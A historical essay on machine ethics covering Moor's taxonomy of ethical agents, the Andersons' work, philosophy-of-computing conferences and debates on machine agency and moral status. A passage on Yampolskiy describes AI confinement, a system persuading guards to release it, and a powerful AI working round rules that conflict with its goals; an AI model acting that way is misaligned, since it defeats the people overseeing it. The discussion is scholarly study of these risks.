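### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's article is four pages long, but later writers have probably borrowed from it more than from any other in the issue. He begins with two quick answers to whether machine ethics exists. One is that it obviously does, because humans are machines and have ethics. The other is that it obviously doesn't, because ethics expresses emotion and machines have none. Moor then separates the senses of "machine ethics", because people who give these answers mean different things by the term.

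Moor calls any computer a normative agent in the sense that it has a purpose and people can judge how well it serves that purpose. Nothing ethical follows from this, since a program that proves theorems badly is just a bad theorem prover. He then distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot jockey in Qatar, which replaced child jockeys. Camel owners had used children because they are small and light, which lets the camels run faster, and the University of Oxford (2017) describes their conditions as slavery or close to it. The robot steers a camel and has no ethics built into it, so its impact has to be judged by what happened to the boys. Moor later gave a more everyday example in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a digital watch that helps its owner arrive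 on time.

An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built constraints into it. A cash machine gives out the right money and an autopilot keeps passengers safe, but neither represents honesty or safety as a moral concept. Moor thinks good software engineering should include such constraints whenever a machine's behaviour affects human lives.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the position and the legal moves and rates each move by how far it helps towards checkmate. An ethical machine would represent a situation, list the possible actions and rate them by an ethical theory. The ethical case is harder because chess players agree on what counts as winning and the rules settle which moves are legal.

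The fourth kind is the full ethical agent, and the standard example is an ordinary adult human. People usually credit such an agent with consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor wonders whether it would be enough for a machine to behave as if it had these qualities, and he doesn't think anyone can be sure that future machines will lack the real ones. Torrance, by contrast, had reserved full moral status for organisms.

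Moor listed five categories at the symposium but merged the last two in the magazine article. The category he dropped seems to have covered machines that are truly autonomous. The Andersons guessed that he did so because people disagree about whether anything humans have developed can be truly autonomous. The change makes the classification easier to defend but leaves it with no separate category for autonomous machines. A program that advises a doctor and a robot that acts without supervision can both be explicit ethical agents, though the robot could do far more damage. Moor accepted part of this consequence when he restated the four kinds in the Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers, where he expressly allows ethical advisers to count as explicit ethical agents.

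Moor identifies building an explicit agent as the current research challenge. He agrees with James Gips, a computer scientist who had written on ethical robots in the 1990s, that it would make a fitting "grand challenge" for computing. He gives three reasons for trying: ethics matters, machines are gaining autonomy, and programming ethics may help people understand it. He attributes the "Difficulty" in his title to how little people understand about ethics and learning, and to machines' lack of common sense and knowledge of the world.

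In their later anthology, Anderson and Anderson report a doubt about the distinction between implicit and explicit agents. A neural network that has learned from moral cases falls somewhere between the two, because it contains no written principle but its designer did not fix each verdict. Susan Anderson accepts Moor's distinction but thinks he missed why it matters. In her view, an explicit agent can justify an action by citing the principle it followed, and people will want that justification before they trust the machine.

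Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. This objection applies easily to the watch, which has effects but does not act in any ordinary sense. Even if Wandmacher is right about the word "agent", the classification still works as a list of ways in which ethics can bear on a machine. The philosophy index PhilPapers still uses the four classes in its summary of machine ethics, and Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether they are still useful for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

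### The case for the field in "Why Machine Ethics?"

Allen, Wallach and Smit had to persuade engineers that the subject was not science fiction. They wrote that they didn't expect robots to enslave anyone and that the benefits of autonomous systems would most likely outweigh the drawbacks. They drew their evidence from ordinary technology. A search engine might collect legally private data without its user's knowledge, and robots were already moving from factories, where only trained workers dealt with them, into homes, hospitals and museums.

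The article's central argument is the argument from complexity. Earlier work by ethicists had shown engineers that they build values into technology, often without noticing. Allen and colleagues argue that this awareness helps but cannot cover situations the engineers fail to predict, which is a reason to build machines that assess their own options. They add that such machines would be commercially attractive because they could work in places where people would otherwise consider them too risky.

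The step from complexity to moral machines is the weakest. If engineers cannot predict a complicated system, adding a moral component gives them one more part whose behaviour they may fail to predict. A simpler machine, or a person with the power to stop the machine, might be safer. Allen and colleagues allow for this objection, writing that if there turn out to be clear limits on developing or managing artificial moral agents, people should rely less on autonomy and intervene more in what machines decide.

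Allen and colleagues also explain why different specialists would build different machines. An engineer might treat ethics as a set of constraints, some hard ("never") and some soft ("unless something more important comes up"). The machine would have a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as every situation fits what its designers predicted. This brings back the difficulty that the constraints were supposed to solve. A philosopher might encode a complete theory, but the consequences of an action have no obvious end, so a utilitarian calculation may never finish. Allen and colleagues ask how a theory can guide people if this problem rules it out for computers. A psychologist might raise the machine in stages, as parents raise children, but this method is not very reliable with children.

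Researchers were sensible to start work before settling whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent. Engineers who had to resolve the question of free will first would never build anything. And if a machine wrongly refuses a patient an operation, the patient is just as badly off whether or not the machine has a mind.

The article later returns to the question in a different form. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think emotion contributes to sound decisions, and good moral judgement may also need a sense of self or an awareness of how others feel. If so, a machine without these faculties would behave worse, and engineers would have to care about them after all. Allen and colleagues conclude that only trying to build such machines will show how close they can get to good moral judgement without these faculties.

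To assess a machine's moral behaviour, Allen and colleagues describe a Moral Turing Test that Allen had considered with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. If the interrogator picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. Allen and colleagues admit that acting like a human may be too low a standard. A machine that always behaved better than people could also fail, because the interrogator could recognise it.

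### The two articles of 2007

The Andersons next presented the material to two other groups of readers. Their ten-page report on the symposium appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal for philosophers and others interested in the theory of AI. The report, meant to summarise and assess the work from Arlington, covers about half of the nineteen papers, including Rzepka and Araki's statistical proposal, which had no follow-up in the magazine. Torrance's view appears in a note. The Andersons also reject cultural relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on what a society approves of. They add that anyone who accepts it could simply have the machine compute what most people in its society consider correct.

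The second article appeared in AAAI's *AI Magazine* in December 2007, so it reached members of the society who had not attended the symposium. Anderson and Anderson think the first challenge on the AI side may be to convince their colleagues that machines need ethical principles at all. Some colleagues thought the subject premature. Others wondered who would deploy such a machine given the legal liability. The Andersons answer that makers of autonomous systems already face liability and that machine ethics can reduce it.

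They answer the philosophical objection about agency differently from Allen and colleagues. They argue that free will and intentions may be necessary for *blaming* an agent, but that a machine needs neither to do the right thing and cite an acceptable principle for it. This is more ambitious than setting the question aside, because they specify which part of morality a machine can have. Their argument doesn't settle who is to blame when the machine gets something wrong.

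The article also criticizes other people's programs more openly than the special issue had. SIROCCO was good at finding relevant past cases but did worse than an ethics review board on the same task. Neural networks can be too sensitive to their training cases and can't give reasons. The proof methods might turn out to be slow or of little practical relevance. Rzepka and Araki wanted a household robot to search the web for what people think of an action, on the principle of "imitating millions, not a few", but the Andersons doubt that users would be content with average conduct.

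In 2006 they recommended starting with a machine that only advises people, partly because the public would accept it more easily and partly because a person could supply the facts and make the hard decisions. By the end of 2007 they were claiming more, and offered an example of a machine that learns a principle from cases and uses it to guide its own behaviour, at least in a limited domain.

### The Cambridge anthology of 2011

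Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' anthology *Machine Ethics* in 2011. It includes all the author groups from the special issue, though not Armen. Moor's magazine article opens the first part under its 2006 title, and Allen, Wallach and Smit appear in the second, on why the field matters. Most of the others are in the fourth part, on methods. Guarini's chapter has a new title, *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), and continues the argument about whether moral judgement needs principles.

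The book brought back much of what the magazine had left out. Its third part, on problems with the whole project, has eight authors, including Torrance, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Deborah Johnson, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, and David Calverley, who had written on the legal status of machines for the symposium. The methods part also includes work from outside the Arlington group, by Gips, by Peter Danielson, who wrote *Artificial Morality*, and by newer teams such as Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. The book therefore contained more disagreement than the magazine. It was also easier for philosophers to cite or put on a reading list because it came from a university press.

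In the general introduction, Anderson and Anderson use the example of a robot, already shown in a demonstration video, that does little more than give an elderly woman reminders. It asks to see her empty pillbox and lectures her about her medicine while a relative watches over the internet, with no sign that she knows. It also promises to tell her when her favourite programme starts. When she has visitors and sends it away, it says, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons see paternalism in the lecture, a probable breach of privacy, a promise that might conflict with a more important duty, and a false suggestion that the machine can love her. The example supports their claim that concern about the ethics of simple machines is overdue, but it is weaker support for giving the robot its own ethical reasoning, since its makers could have removed the lecture and the remark about love.

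The contributors also disagreed about that aim. Susan Anderson still supported it, though she would keep autonomous machines out of areas where experts disagree about what is right. McLaren, Helen Seville and Deborah Field were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for both the first part and the last, expected machines eventually to do anything a human can and perhaps to become more intelligent than people. He thought people should teach them their responsibilities before then. Six years earlier, the symposium chairs had turned down Hibbard's full paper on that subject.

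## Conferences on computing and philosophy and on computer ethics

Philosophers had been holding conferences about computers for almost twenty years when the AAAI symposium met in Arlington. According to the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) in its *History*, the first computing and philosophy (CAP) conference took place at Cleveland State University in March 1986. It was a workshop for people who wrote teaching software for philosophy courses. As more philosophers got computers, the conferences widened to cover all the ways computing was changing the discipline, a change members call the "computational turn". Ethics was a small part of the programme. Robin Hill of the University of Wyoming went through the old programmes and found mostly logic, software principles, models of computation and knowledge representation, with some talks on norms of communication and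 open source.

### From regional meetings to one yearly conference

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted the Computing and Philosophy conference every summer but one from 1993 to 2000. Oregon State University started a western series in 2001. The first European conference was in Glasgow in March 2003, and the first for Asia and the Pacific was in Canberra that November. Members of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) ratified its constitution in 2004. IACAP lists 17 regional meetings from 2005 to 2010, including two in Mexico City, but the list omits at least one, held in Munich in October 2010.

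In 2010, as Luciano Floridi handed over the presidency to Anthony Beavers, IACAP decided to merge its regional conferences into a single annual conference. The first took place in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 2011, and the next was part of the joint congress with AISB in Birmingham. The conference still alternates between Europe and North America, and IACAP now lists the ethics of AI and robotics among its regular themes.

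These conferences chose speakers on the basis of abstracts. For the European conference of June 2005 in Västerås, Sweden, the call, *E-CAP2005@MDH SWEDEN*, set 28 January for extended abstracts, 1 March for decisions and 25 August for finished papers, nearly three months after the meeting. Authors could therefore revise their papers in response to objections raised there, which computer science conferences with printed proceedings rarely allow. Referees often had to judge papers before they were written.

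Publication was more selective than the conference programmes. Dodig-Crnkovic and Stuart (2006), in *Selected Papers From ECAP 2005*, turned some of the Västerås talks into a journal issue. Speakers gave more than eighty papers at the 2007 conference in the Netherlands, and the later book included eighteen, after several referees had read each one.

### The two computer ethics series

Two other series dealt with computer ethics. Simon Rogerson and Terrell Ward Bynum started ETHICOMP in 1995. CEPE (Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry) followed in the late 1990s and belongs to the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT). CEPE is the more philosophical of the two, while ETHICOMP also asks for case studies and lessons from practice and invites people from business, government and law.

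The computing and philosophy community overlapped a good deal with the computer ethics community. Rogerson and Bynum were two of the four directors of the conference at Linköping in September 2005, and Southern Connecticut State University's *ETHICOMP 2005* lists INSEIT among the sponsors. Bynum had given a keynote on the foundations of information ethics in Västerås three months earlier. Authors submitted abstracts or proposals and a programme committee chose among them, as at the CAP meetings.

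Machine ethics fitted less easily into computer ethics conferences, because computer ethics is mainly about what people do with computers. In September 2010 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen posted the call for the next ETHICOMP, whose theme was the social impact of social computing, on their blog, Moral Machines (2010). The long list of suggested areas included "agent technology" and wireless technology, but nothing on machines that make ethical decisions.

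The blog shows which events Wallach and Allen, two central members of the field, thought worth announcing. In late 2008, Moral Machines (2008) carried calls for a roboethics workshop at the IEEE robotics conference in Kobe and for an AISB symposium called "Killer Robots or Friendly Fridges". In the second half of 2010, Wallach and Allen announced a law and robotics conference in Tilburg, with Wallach as a keynote speaker, and a workshop on robot arms control in Berlin. They announced no CAP or CEPE meeting in either period, although CAP conferences took place in Bangalore, Pittsburgh and Munich during those periods. This may mean little, because Allen taught at Indiana University, which hosted the North American CAP conference in 2008 and 2009, so he had little need of a blog to hear about it.

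### Enschede, June 2007

The fifth European CAP conference met at the University of Twente in Enschede from 21 to 23 June 2007, with Philip Brey as programme chair. Gianmarco Veruggio, who had organised the Sanremo symposium on roboethics, chaired a track on the philosophy and ethics of robotics. Lovink (2007) forwarded the announcement to a Dutch mailing list as *Fifth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy @ University of Twente*. According to the announcement, the track was needed because robots were arriving quickly, users would face new psychological, ethical, social and economic problems, and designers would carry more responsibility. The announcement is about roboethics and does not mention giving robots ethics of their own.

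Peter Asaro's "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" reached the widest audience of these papers. Asaro asks how robots fit into the philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of just war, which sets rules for when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. The theory assumes that people make the decisions and bear the risks. A state that sends machines risks fewer of its own citizens, so it may find it easier to start a war. Asaro concludes that the principles meant to govern war conflict deeply with people's intuitions about autonomous weapons.

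Asaro's paper appeared in the conference book. In May 2009 the magazine *H+* interviewed him about it, and the gadget news site Engadget covered the interview in *Philosopher ponders the implications of robot warfare* (2009). PhilArchive lists 33 citations of the paper, a respectable number for a chapter in conference proceedings, and 120 of Moor's article on the four kinds of ethical agent. Asaro also took part in the Berlin workshop of September 2010, which produced a statement that machines must not decide on the use of force in war. In July 2011 he presented "Is There a Human Right Not to Be Killed by a Machine?" at the CAP conference in Aarhus.

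### Aarhus, July 2011

Charles Ess organised the first united conference, at Aarhus University from 4 to 6 July 2011, and Ruth Hagengruber chaired the programme. The proceedings, IACAP's *The Computational Turn* (2011), contain 90 papers in ten tracks. Judging by their titles, about ten deal with the ethics of robots or with machines as moral agents. Two of the five plenary talks were also on these subjects.

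Beavers devoted his presidential address to whether ethics is computable. Kant held that "ought" implies "can", since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beavers added that it also implies "might not", because there is no point in telling someone to do what they cannot fail to do. A machine with real duties would therefore have to be able to do wrong, and he had argued in 2009 that building such a machine would be wrong. The alternative is a machine that can only behave well. It has no conscience and feels no responsibility, so people can call it moral only by changing what the word means. Once they are used to the new meaning, they may start to think that humans can do without a conscience too. Beavers called this the threat of "moral nihilism", but left open whether it would be the end of ethics or an overdue redefinition.

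In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, James Moor (2007) had defended the kind of machine that worried Beavers. He suggests that people connect ethics with free will because humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest. Nobody has to build these weaknesses into a robot, so robots could be "more like angels than us". This seems a good reason to build such robots, because a patient gains nothing from a nurse's temptation to neglect her. Beavers's point still holds as a warning about language, but he offered no evidence for his most serious claim, a prediction that people will lower their standards for one another because of how they talk about machines.

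John Sullins received an IACAP award for his research and used his lecture to answer another objection, that machines can't have practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a particular situation requires. He proposed a system modelled on Watson, the IBM computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February. It would search documents for earlier cases that resemble the robot's situation and use them to reach a more nuanced decision. Six years earlier in Arlington, Bruce McLaren had presented a working program that retrieved similar cases in engineering ethics. Sullins wanted to search ordinary text as well, so that nobody would have to translate every case into a special notation. He would still have had to show that the cases a search engine finds are the morally relevant ones.

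Among the track papers, Shannon Vallor's "Carebots and Caregivers" has continued to attract readers. Vallor asks what carers might lose, since looking after someone is one way people learn patience and empathy. Most writers on care robots ask instead what happens to the old or sick person. A longer version came out the same year in *Philosophy & Technology*, in an issue on *Robotics* that Sullins edited. The deadline for that issue was in January, so the article cannot have come out of the conference, though Vallor found an audience for it there. Ryan Tonkens spoke on automated warfare and Ronald Arkin on robots that deceive. Several people from Arlington were there too, but Marcello Guarini, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord gave papers about machine minds.

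### Delaware, June 2015

CEPE and IACAP met jointly at the University of Delaware in June 2015, hosted by Tom Powers, the philosopher who had tested whether a machine could apply Kant's ethics. A committee put together a programme of 31 talks and six symposia from papers and proposals submitted in February. In a report for the Center for Digital Ethics and Policy, Owen King describes two talks with opposite views on when machine ethics becomes necessary.

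Bringsjord wanted to measure how dangerous a machine is by combining its power and its degree of autonomy. An industrial trash compactor is powerful but fairly safe when a person operates it, while one that chose for itself what to crush would be more dangerous. To make "degree of autonomy" precise enough for a robot, he listed what an autonomous action requires: the robot performs the action, has considered both doing it and not doing it, wants to do it, decides to do it, and could have done either. He had already written a logic for weakness of will and run it on a robot, and he planned to do the same for autonomy.

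Mario Verdicchio thought this list was too short. He held that a machine needs ethics only if it sets its own goals, because otherwise it is still serving someone else's purposes, however complicated it is. King objects that machines can find means to a fixed goal that no programmer expected, and that someone has to keep those means within acceptable limits. For example, a delivery robot told only to be quick may take a short cut through a playground. King leaves open whether such limits count as ethics or are just extra goals, though he would call them ethics if they spell out recognisably ethical concepts.

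A symposium on sex robots, with Ess, Vallor and Mariarosaria Taddeo as speakers, was closer to roboethics. Vallor argued that people mature partly by getting used to imperfect human bodies, and that someone who slept only with robots might keep an adolescent's disgust at such bodies and the vices that go with it. Deborah Johnson replied from the audience that people might learn the same virtues elsewhere. Vallor answered that the loss would also affect other parts of life. Which of them is right depends on how people acquire character traits, and the panel included no psychologist.

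The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society hosted the 2017 meeting at Stanford. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had co-written a report on military robots for the US Navy, organised it.

### What the programmes offered and who was missing

At these conferences a speaker could ask whether machine ethics made sense at all. Beavers spent a plenary hour on the meaning of "ought", which the main track of an AI conference would hardly have accepted. Questions about war and care, where the hard part is to say what is wrong and why, also received proper philosophical criticism. Philosophers could also earn some recognition. Sullins's prize was for research in computing and philosophy, another was for graduate students, and in 2011 IACAP paid travel grants to younger members for the first time. Few others offered anything similar. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and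 Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Asaro said he was disappointed in his profession and that "only a handful of groups" were organising conferences and publications connecting philosophy with real-world computing.

Few of the people who were building the systems in question appear in the programmes. Some builders came to Aarhus, including Arkin, Bringsjord and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, but they were already interested in philosophy. None of the 90 titles mentions machine learning, which was by then used to select what millions of people saw on the web. The format did not suit engineers either. Asaro's paper has two pages in the proceedings and Arkin's paper on deception has three, which is too short to present a method, an experiment and results that another laboratory could check.

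The gap was probably wider at meetings devoted to ethics alone. In March 2009 the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics held two sessions on Wallach and Allen's book in Cincinnati. Wallach and Allen report on Moral Machines (2009) that both commentators in the Friday session, James Wallace and Michael Pritchard, found the book stimulating but the technical details "a bit beyond them". Wallace still raised a good problem for engineers. People keep track of property without effort, as when they take one coat and not another or drive around a field instead of through it, and a robot would need the same familiarity with human life before any of its moral rules could be useful. An audience of roboticists could have told him how much progress they had made on this problem.

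### Thessaloniki, October 2011: is machine ethics the wrong approach?

Meanwhile, speakers from outside the usual group of machine ethicists had begun to use the CAP conferences to criticise the field's narrow scope. At the University of Tokyo in October 2009, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton presented "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence". They were connected with the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned about machines more intelligent than people. They pointed out that machine ethicists usually imagine agents between present software and humans in ability, which engineers improve gradually while society monitors them. The development of machines at or above the human level need not be gradual or monitored. In Munich a year later, Shulman and Joshua Fox argued that great intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent. Mark Waser's talk in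 Aarhus, "Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence", appears to be a reply to them.

Vincent Müller organised the conference Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. It brought together philosophers, AI researchers and cognitive scientists, and was not part of the Computing and Philosophy (CAP) series. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach" there, and the paper appeared in the conference volume in 2013.

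Yampolskiy makes two main arguments against machine ethics. The first is that people disagree about ethics, so no code that engineers might install could satisfy humanity as a whole. Most of the literature, he says, consists of philosophers arguing over which code to choose. His second argument is that even a machine that passed the Moral Turing Test would not be good enough, because it would behave like a human, and humans sometimes do terrible things. People would not accept that from a machine, especially a very powerful one. He concludes that people need machines that are safe and obey the law, not machines that debate right and wrong.

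He proposed replacing machine ethics with a science of safety engineering. One part of it is confinement, in which researchers would keep an advanced system in a sealed environment and restrict its communication, because a sufficiently clever system might persuade its guards to let it out. The more ambitious part is a challenge to computer scientists to build systems that can prove they are safe and will stay safe under *recursive self-improvement*, in which a program repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. He wanted a proof because testing the current version reveals little about later ones. He also thought that some research on general AI was too dangerous to go ahead without review, and he opposed giving machines rights.

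Yampolskiy and Fox developed the argument in "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", published in the journal *Topoi* in 2013. They now held that it was also misguided to try to limit the harm an AI can do by constraining its behaviour. A highly intelligent system whose goals conflict with a rule will look for a way round it, and may find one that the people who wrote the rule failed to close off. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore wanted systems whose goals are to bring about what humans value, with a proof that the system will keep those goals however often it rewrites itself. They saw confinement as at most a temporary precaution.

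The best reply combines points that machine ethicists had mostly made before 2011. In November 2008, on Moral Machines, Susan and Michael Anderson answered a similar doubt about disagreement and complained that Wallach and Allen's book misrepresented them. They wrote that bioethicists agree about many particular cases, and that machines should not deal with people in areas where there is no agreement. They conceded that without some agreed cases the project "could not even get started". Moor had also argued that robots need not be perfect to be competent, and that people could test them one area at a time by judging how well they justify their decisions. He thought a robot might distribute aid after a hurricane more fairly than officials had after Katrina. Allen and his co-authors had said in 2006 that behaving like a human was probably too low a standard, so Yampolskiy's second step was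 not new to them.

Wallach and Allen had also considered limiting the situations machines face instead of giving them ethics. In October 2008 they listed six strategies for preventing harm by robots, the first of which was to "keep them in stupid situations", where designers can predict the result of everything the machine might do. They rated its chance of success as extremely low, because engineers were already building systems they could not always predict and customers wanted more of them. Because this argument is about what the market will do, it leaves open whether confinement would be wise for a few very dangerous systems in a laboratory.

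The strongest part of the reply is that nobody can say what is safe without making ethical choices. In 2010 the Andersons put one of their ethical principles into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, how much good the medicine does, and how quickly that benefit is lost. From this the robot works out when to remind the patient again and when to e-mail the doctor. A safety engineer who called the same machine a medical device would still have to weigh a patient's autonomy against her health when setting the safety threshold at which it reports a competent adult who has decided not to take a pill. If the robot reports too early it overrides her wishes, and if it reports too late she may come to harm.

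Yampolskiy and Fox had in effect accepted this by 2013, since a machine that maximises what humans value needs an account of what they value, and of whose values count when those values conflict. But the machine ethicists had no answer to the other half of the challenge, which was to show that a machine's principles would survive if it could rewrite them. MedEthEx and the Nao robot could not rewrite their own principles, so their makers never had to show this.

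## Symposia of the British AI society, and the Birmingham congress of 2012

AISB, the British AI society, holds all the symposia of its yearly convention at one university in the same week. Each symposium has its own organisers, call for papers, referees and volume of proceedings. In 2012, a hundred years after Alan Turing's birth, AISB merged its convention with IACAP's conference to form the AISB/IACAP World Congress, which met at the University of Birmingham from 2 to 6 July. Apart from six invited plenary talks, every paper belonged to a symposium.

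The proceedings, AISB's *38th Annual Convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), fill 14 volumes. The volumes on social computing and on unconventional computing each list 21 contributions, while two others have three papers each. A volume on Turing and the arts includes two papers on surrealism. At AISB, a paper on what people owe to robots competed only with others on the same theme, rather than with papers on every other part of AI, as it would have at a conference with a single programme committee.

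In AISB's *Call* for the symposium on machine morality, the organisers asked for anonymous abstracts of 500 to 800 words by 2 March and promised decisions two weeks later, on 16 March. Final papers were due six weeks after that, on 27 April, so that participants could have the proceedings before the congress. The organisers published no acceptance rate. AISB organisers chose 15 of about 30 submissions for a symposium on AI, consciousness and ethics planned for July 2026, but the subject was much more popular by then, so the rate in 2012 may have been higher.

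### The ethics track

The congress's ethics track consisted of three symposia with 30 contributions in total. The largest was The Machine Question, on 3 and 4 July, with 13 papers and four posters. David Gunkel, a communication scholar at Northern Illinois University, organised it with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath and Steve Torrance, who had defended the special status of organisms in Arlington in 2005. In their foreword to *The Machine Question*, the organisers trace the symposium to July 1986, when Bryson lent Gunkel a laundry token in a Chicago apartment building. Twenty years later he contacted her about a chapter of a book he was writing, and they found that they disagreed about whether AI could be a moral subject. Torrance, who had run many AISB symposia, helped them turn the disagreement into a meeting.

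Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson gave the track's keynote, "The Relationship Between Intelligent, Autonomously Functioning Machines and Ethics", during this symposium.

Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello organised the second symposium, Moral Cognition and Theory of Mind, which had ten papers. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. A machine that judges people's behaviour would need something like it to distinguish stepping on someone's foot by accident from doing it on purpose. Judging by the titles, this symposium was closer to the engineering work of the Arlington meeting, and several of the same people came. Bello and Selmer Bringsjord contributed two papers, one of them on "first computational steps" towards a machine that attributes responsibility. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen returned to the Moral Turing Test.

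The third symposium, on a framework for responsible research and innovation in AI, had only three papers. Bernd Stahl, Marina Jirotka and Grace Eden edited its proceedings. The papers covered robots in the care of old people, a set of British principles for robotics, and good reasons for making "bad bots". All three subjects belong more to roboethics than to machine ethics.

The organisers of the two larger symposia wrote or co-wrote six of the 23 full papers. This suggests that the field was still small, and it means that some of the people selecting papers had their own under consideration. Related work also appeared elsewhere in the congress. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who had proposed a statistical "safety valve" in Arlington, co-wrote a paper on an Aristotelian approach to machine ethics, which AISB lists in the volume on dialogue systems. Bill Hibbard, whose full paper the Arlington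 chairs had rejected, co-wrote a paper on Turing tests.

### Can a machine be a moral agent?

A moral agent is someone whom others can properly hold responsible for what they do. Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby, in the first paper of *The Machine Question*, reject the view, which they attribute to Wallach, that producing the right results is enough. An agent must also act for the right reasons and by the right means. They set out a series of requirements, most of which rest on the ones before:

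1. The agent belongs to a community that shares moral reasons, and has a body with which it can act.
2. It is alive, in the sense that it continually produces and maintains itself. It need not be made of cells or have evolved.
3. It is conscious of itself and has a concept of morality that it can apply to particular cases.
4. It can show others that it is a moral agent, through language or some other system of signs.

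No existing machine comes close to being a moral agent. Parthemore and Whitby still think that people should treat some everyday artefacts *as if* they were moral agents, which people often fail to do. They think people should not treat autonomous military robots this way, but too readily do.

The requirement of life is the easiest to doubt. If a machine met all the other requirements, it is hard to see why it should escape blame for a cruel decision because it does not rebuild its own parts. Parthemore and Whitby base this requirement on autopoiesis, the theory Torrance had used in Arlington, and add that nothing can mean anything to a system for which nothing has value. Readers who accept this need no separate argument against today's machines, but others could drop the requirement of life and keep the rest.

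Gunkel attacks the whole method in "A Vindication of the Rights of Machines". He argues that philosophers once reserved moral agency for human beings, then extended it to "persons" so that it would not depend on species. But they disagree about what a person is, and many fall back on consciousness, which has no agreed definition either. Even with a definition, nobody could check whether another being is conscious, because each of us has direct access only to our own mind. Gunkel concludes that strictly applying the test would leave people uncertain whether they are moral agents themselves, not that machines are moral agents.

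Gunkel's argument proves less than it seems to. People disagree about when a hill becomes a mountain, but nobody doubts that Everest is one. A vague concept of agency can likewise exclude a pocket calculator and include an ordinary adult. The argument is stronger for cases in the middle, where a machine behaves like a person but its inner workings are different.

Bryson defined moral action without referring to consciousness. An individual acts morally if it has more than one possible action, its society considers one of them more socially beneficial, and it can recognise which one that is and act accordingly. Some animals meet this definition. Bryson once took back a piece of a visitor's sweater that a capuchin monkey had snatched, breaking the monkeys' rule that possession is ownership. The whole colony barked at her, including monkeys in separate housing who had not seen what happened.

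On this definition, programmers can already make machines that recognise the more acceptable action and choose it. Bryson's concern is what this means for responsibility. She borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people call an action free when they have no better explanation for it than the individual's own responsibility. To say that a robot acted of its own volition, its makers would have to hide its workings so well that nobody could otherwise predict its behaviour. They would then give up a responsibility they could have kept. If a dog or a car kills a child, the owner may be guilty of manslaughter but not murder, and Bryson asks why a robot should be different.

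Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a way to assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions when no one seems to be responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that armies should not use such weapons, because if one committed a war crime, it would be unfair to punish the programmers and pointless to punish the machine. Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a senior officer agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the robot does, as one of the conditions of holding a prestigious post. The officer would also get the credit when the robot does well. If nobody accepts these terms, the army should not deploy the robot.

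The proposal would give at least one person a strong motive for caution, since a bad decision to deploy could mean life in prison. But consent alone does not make a punishment just. A parent could volunteer to go to prison in place of an adult child, and no court should allow it. Punishing the officer is easier to justify, because she decides whether to send the robot out. But if that decision is what justifies punishing her, she deserves punishment for making it recklessly, and the "blank check" adds little. In the cases that troubled Sparrow, where she had no reason to expect a crime, the proposal would still punish her even though her only mistake was signing.

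### Can people owe a machine anything?

Moral patients, which Torrance had called moral targets in 2005, are beings to which people owe consideration for their own sake. John Basl, in "Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)", argues that a being's moral status depends on its capacities, not its species or material. If scientists made a chimpanzee as intelligent as a person, even a keen defender of animal experiments would have to protect it as a person. For the same reason, a machine with a mental life like ours would be our moral equal.

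But engineers are more likely to build minds quite unlike ours, so Basl asks which capacities matter. He first imagines a machine that experiences colours and nothing else. Switching it off might be a loss to science, but it would not wrong the machine. Then he imagines one that has the sensation people call pain but cannot mind it. Causing that sensation would not harm it either, because it "would not be capable of caring". The capacity for attitudes towards its experiences, such as liking or disliking them, gives a being interests of this kind.

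Basl adds that something may have interests without being conscious. Some environmental ethicists think a plant has interests because its parts work towards ends such as growth, and a machine could also be organised towards ends. Basl accepts for the sake of argument that this might give machines a welfare, but thinks it makes no practical difference. There is no evidence that current machines have conscious interests. Even someone who suspects they do has no idea what the machines like or dislike, and nobody can have a duty to respect preferences that are impossible to discover.

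The last step is sound, but ignorance does not remove every duty. A vet who cannot tell whether an unfamiliar animal is in pain has a reason to find out and, until then, to be gentle. Similarly, we might have a duty to study the question in machines before building any for which the answer is in doubt.

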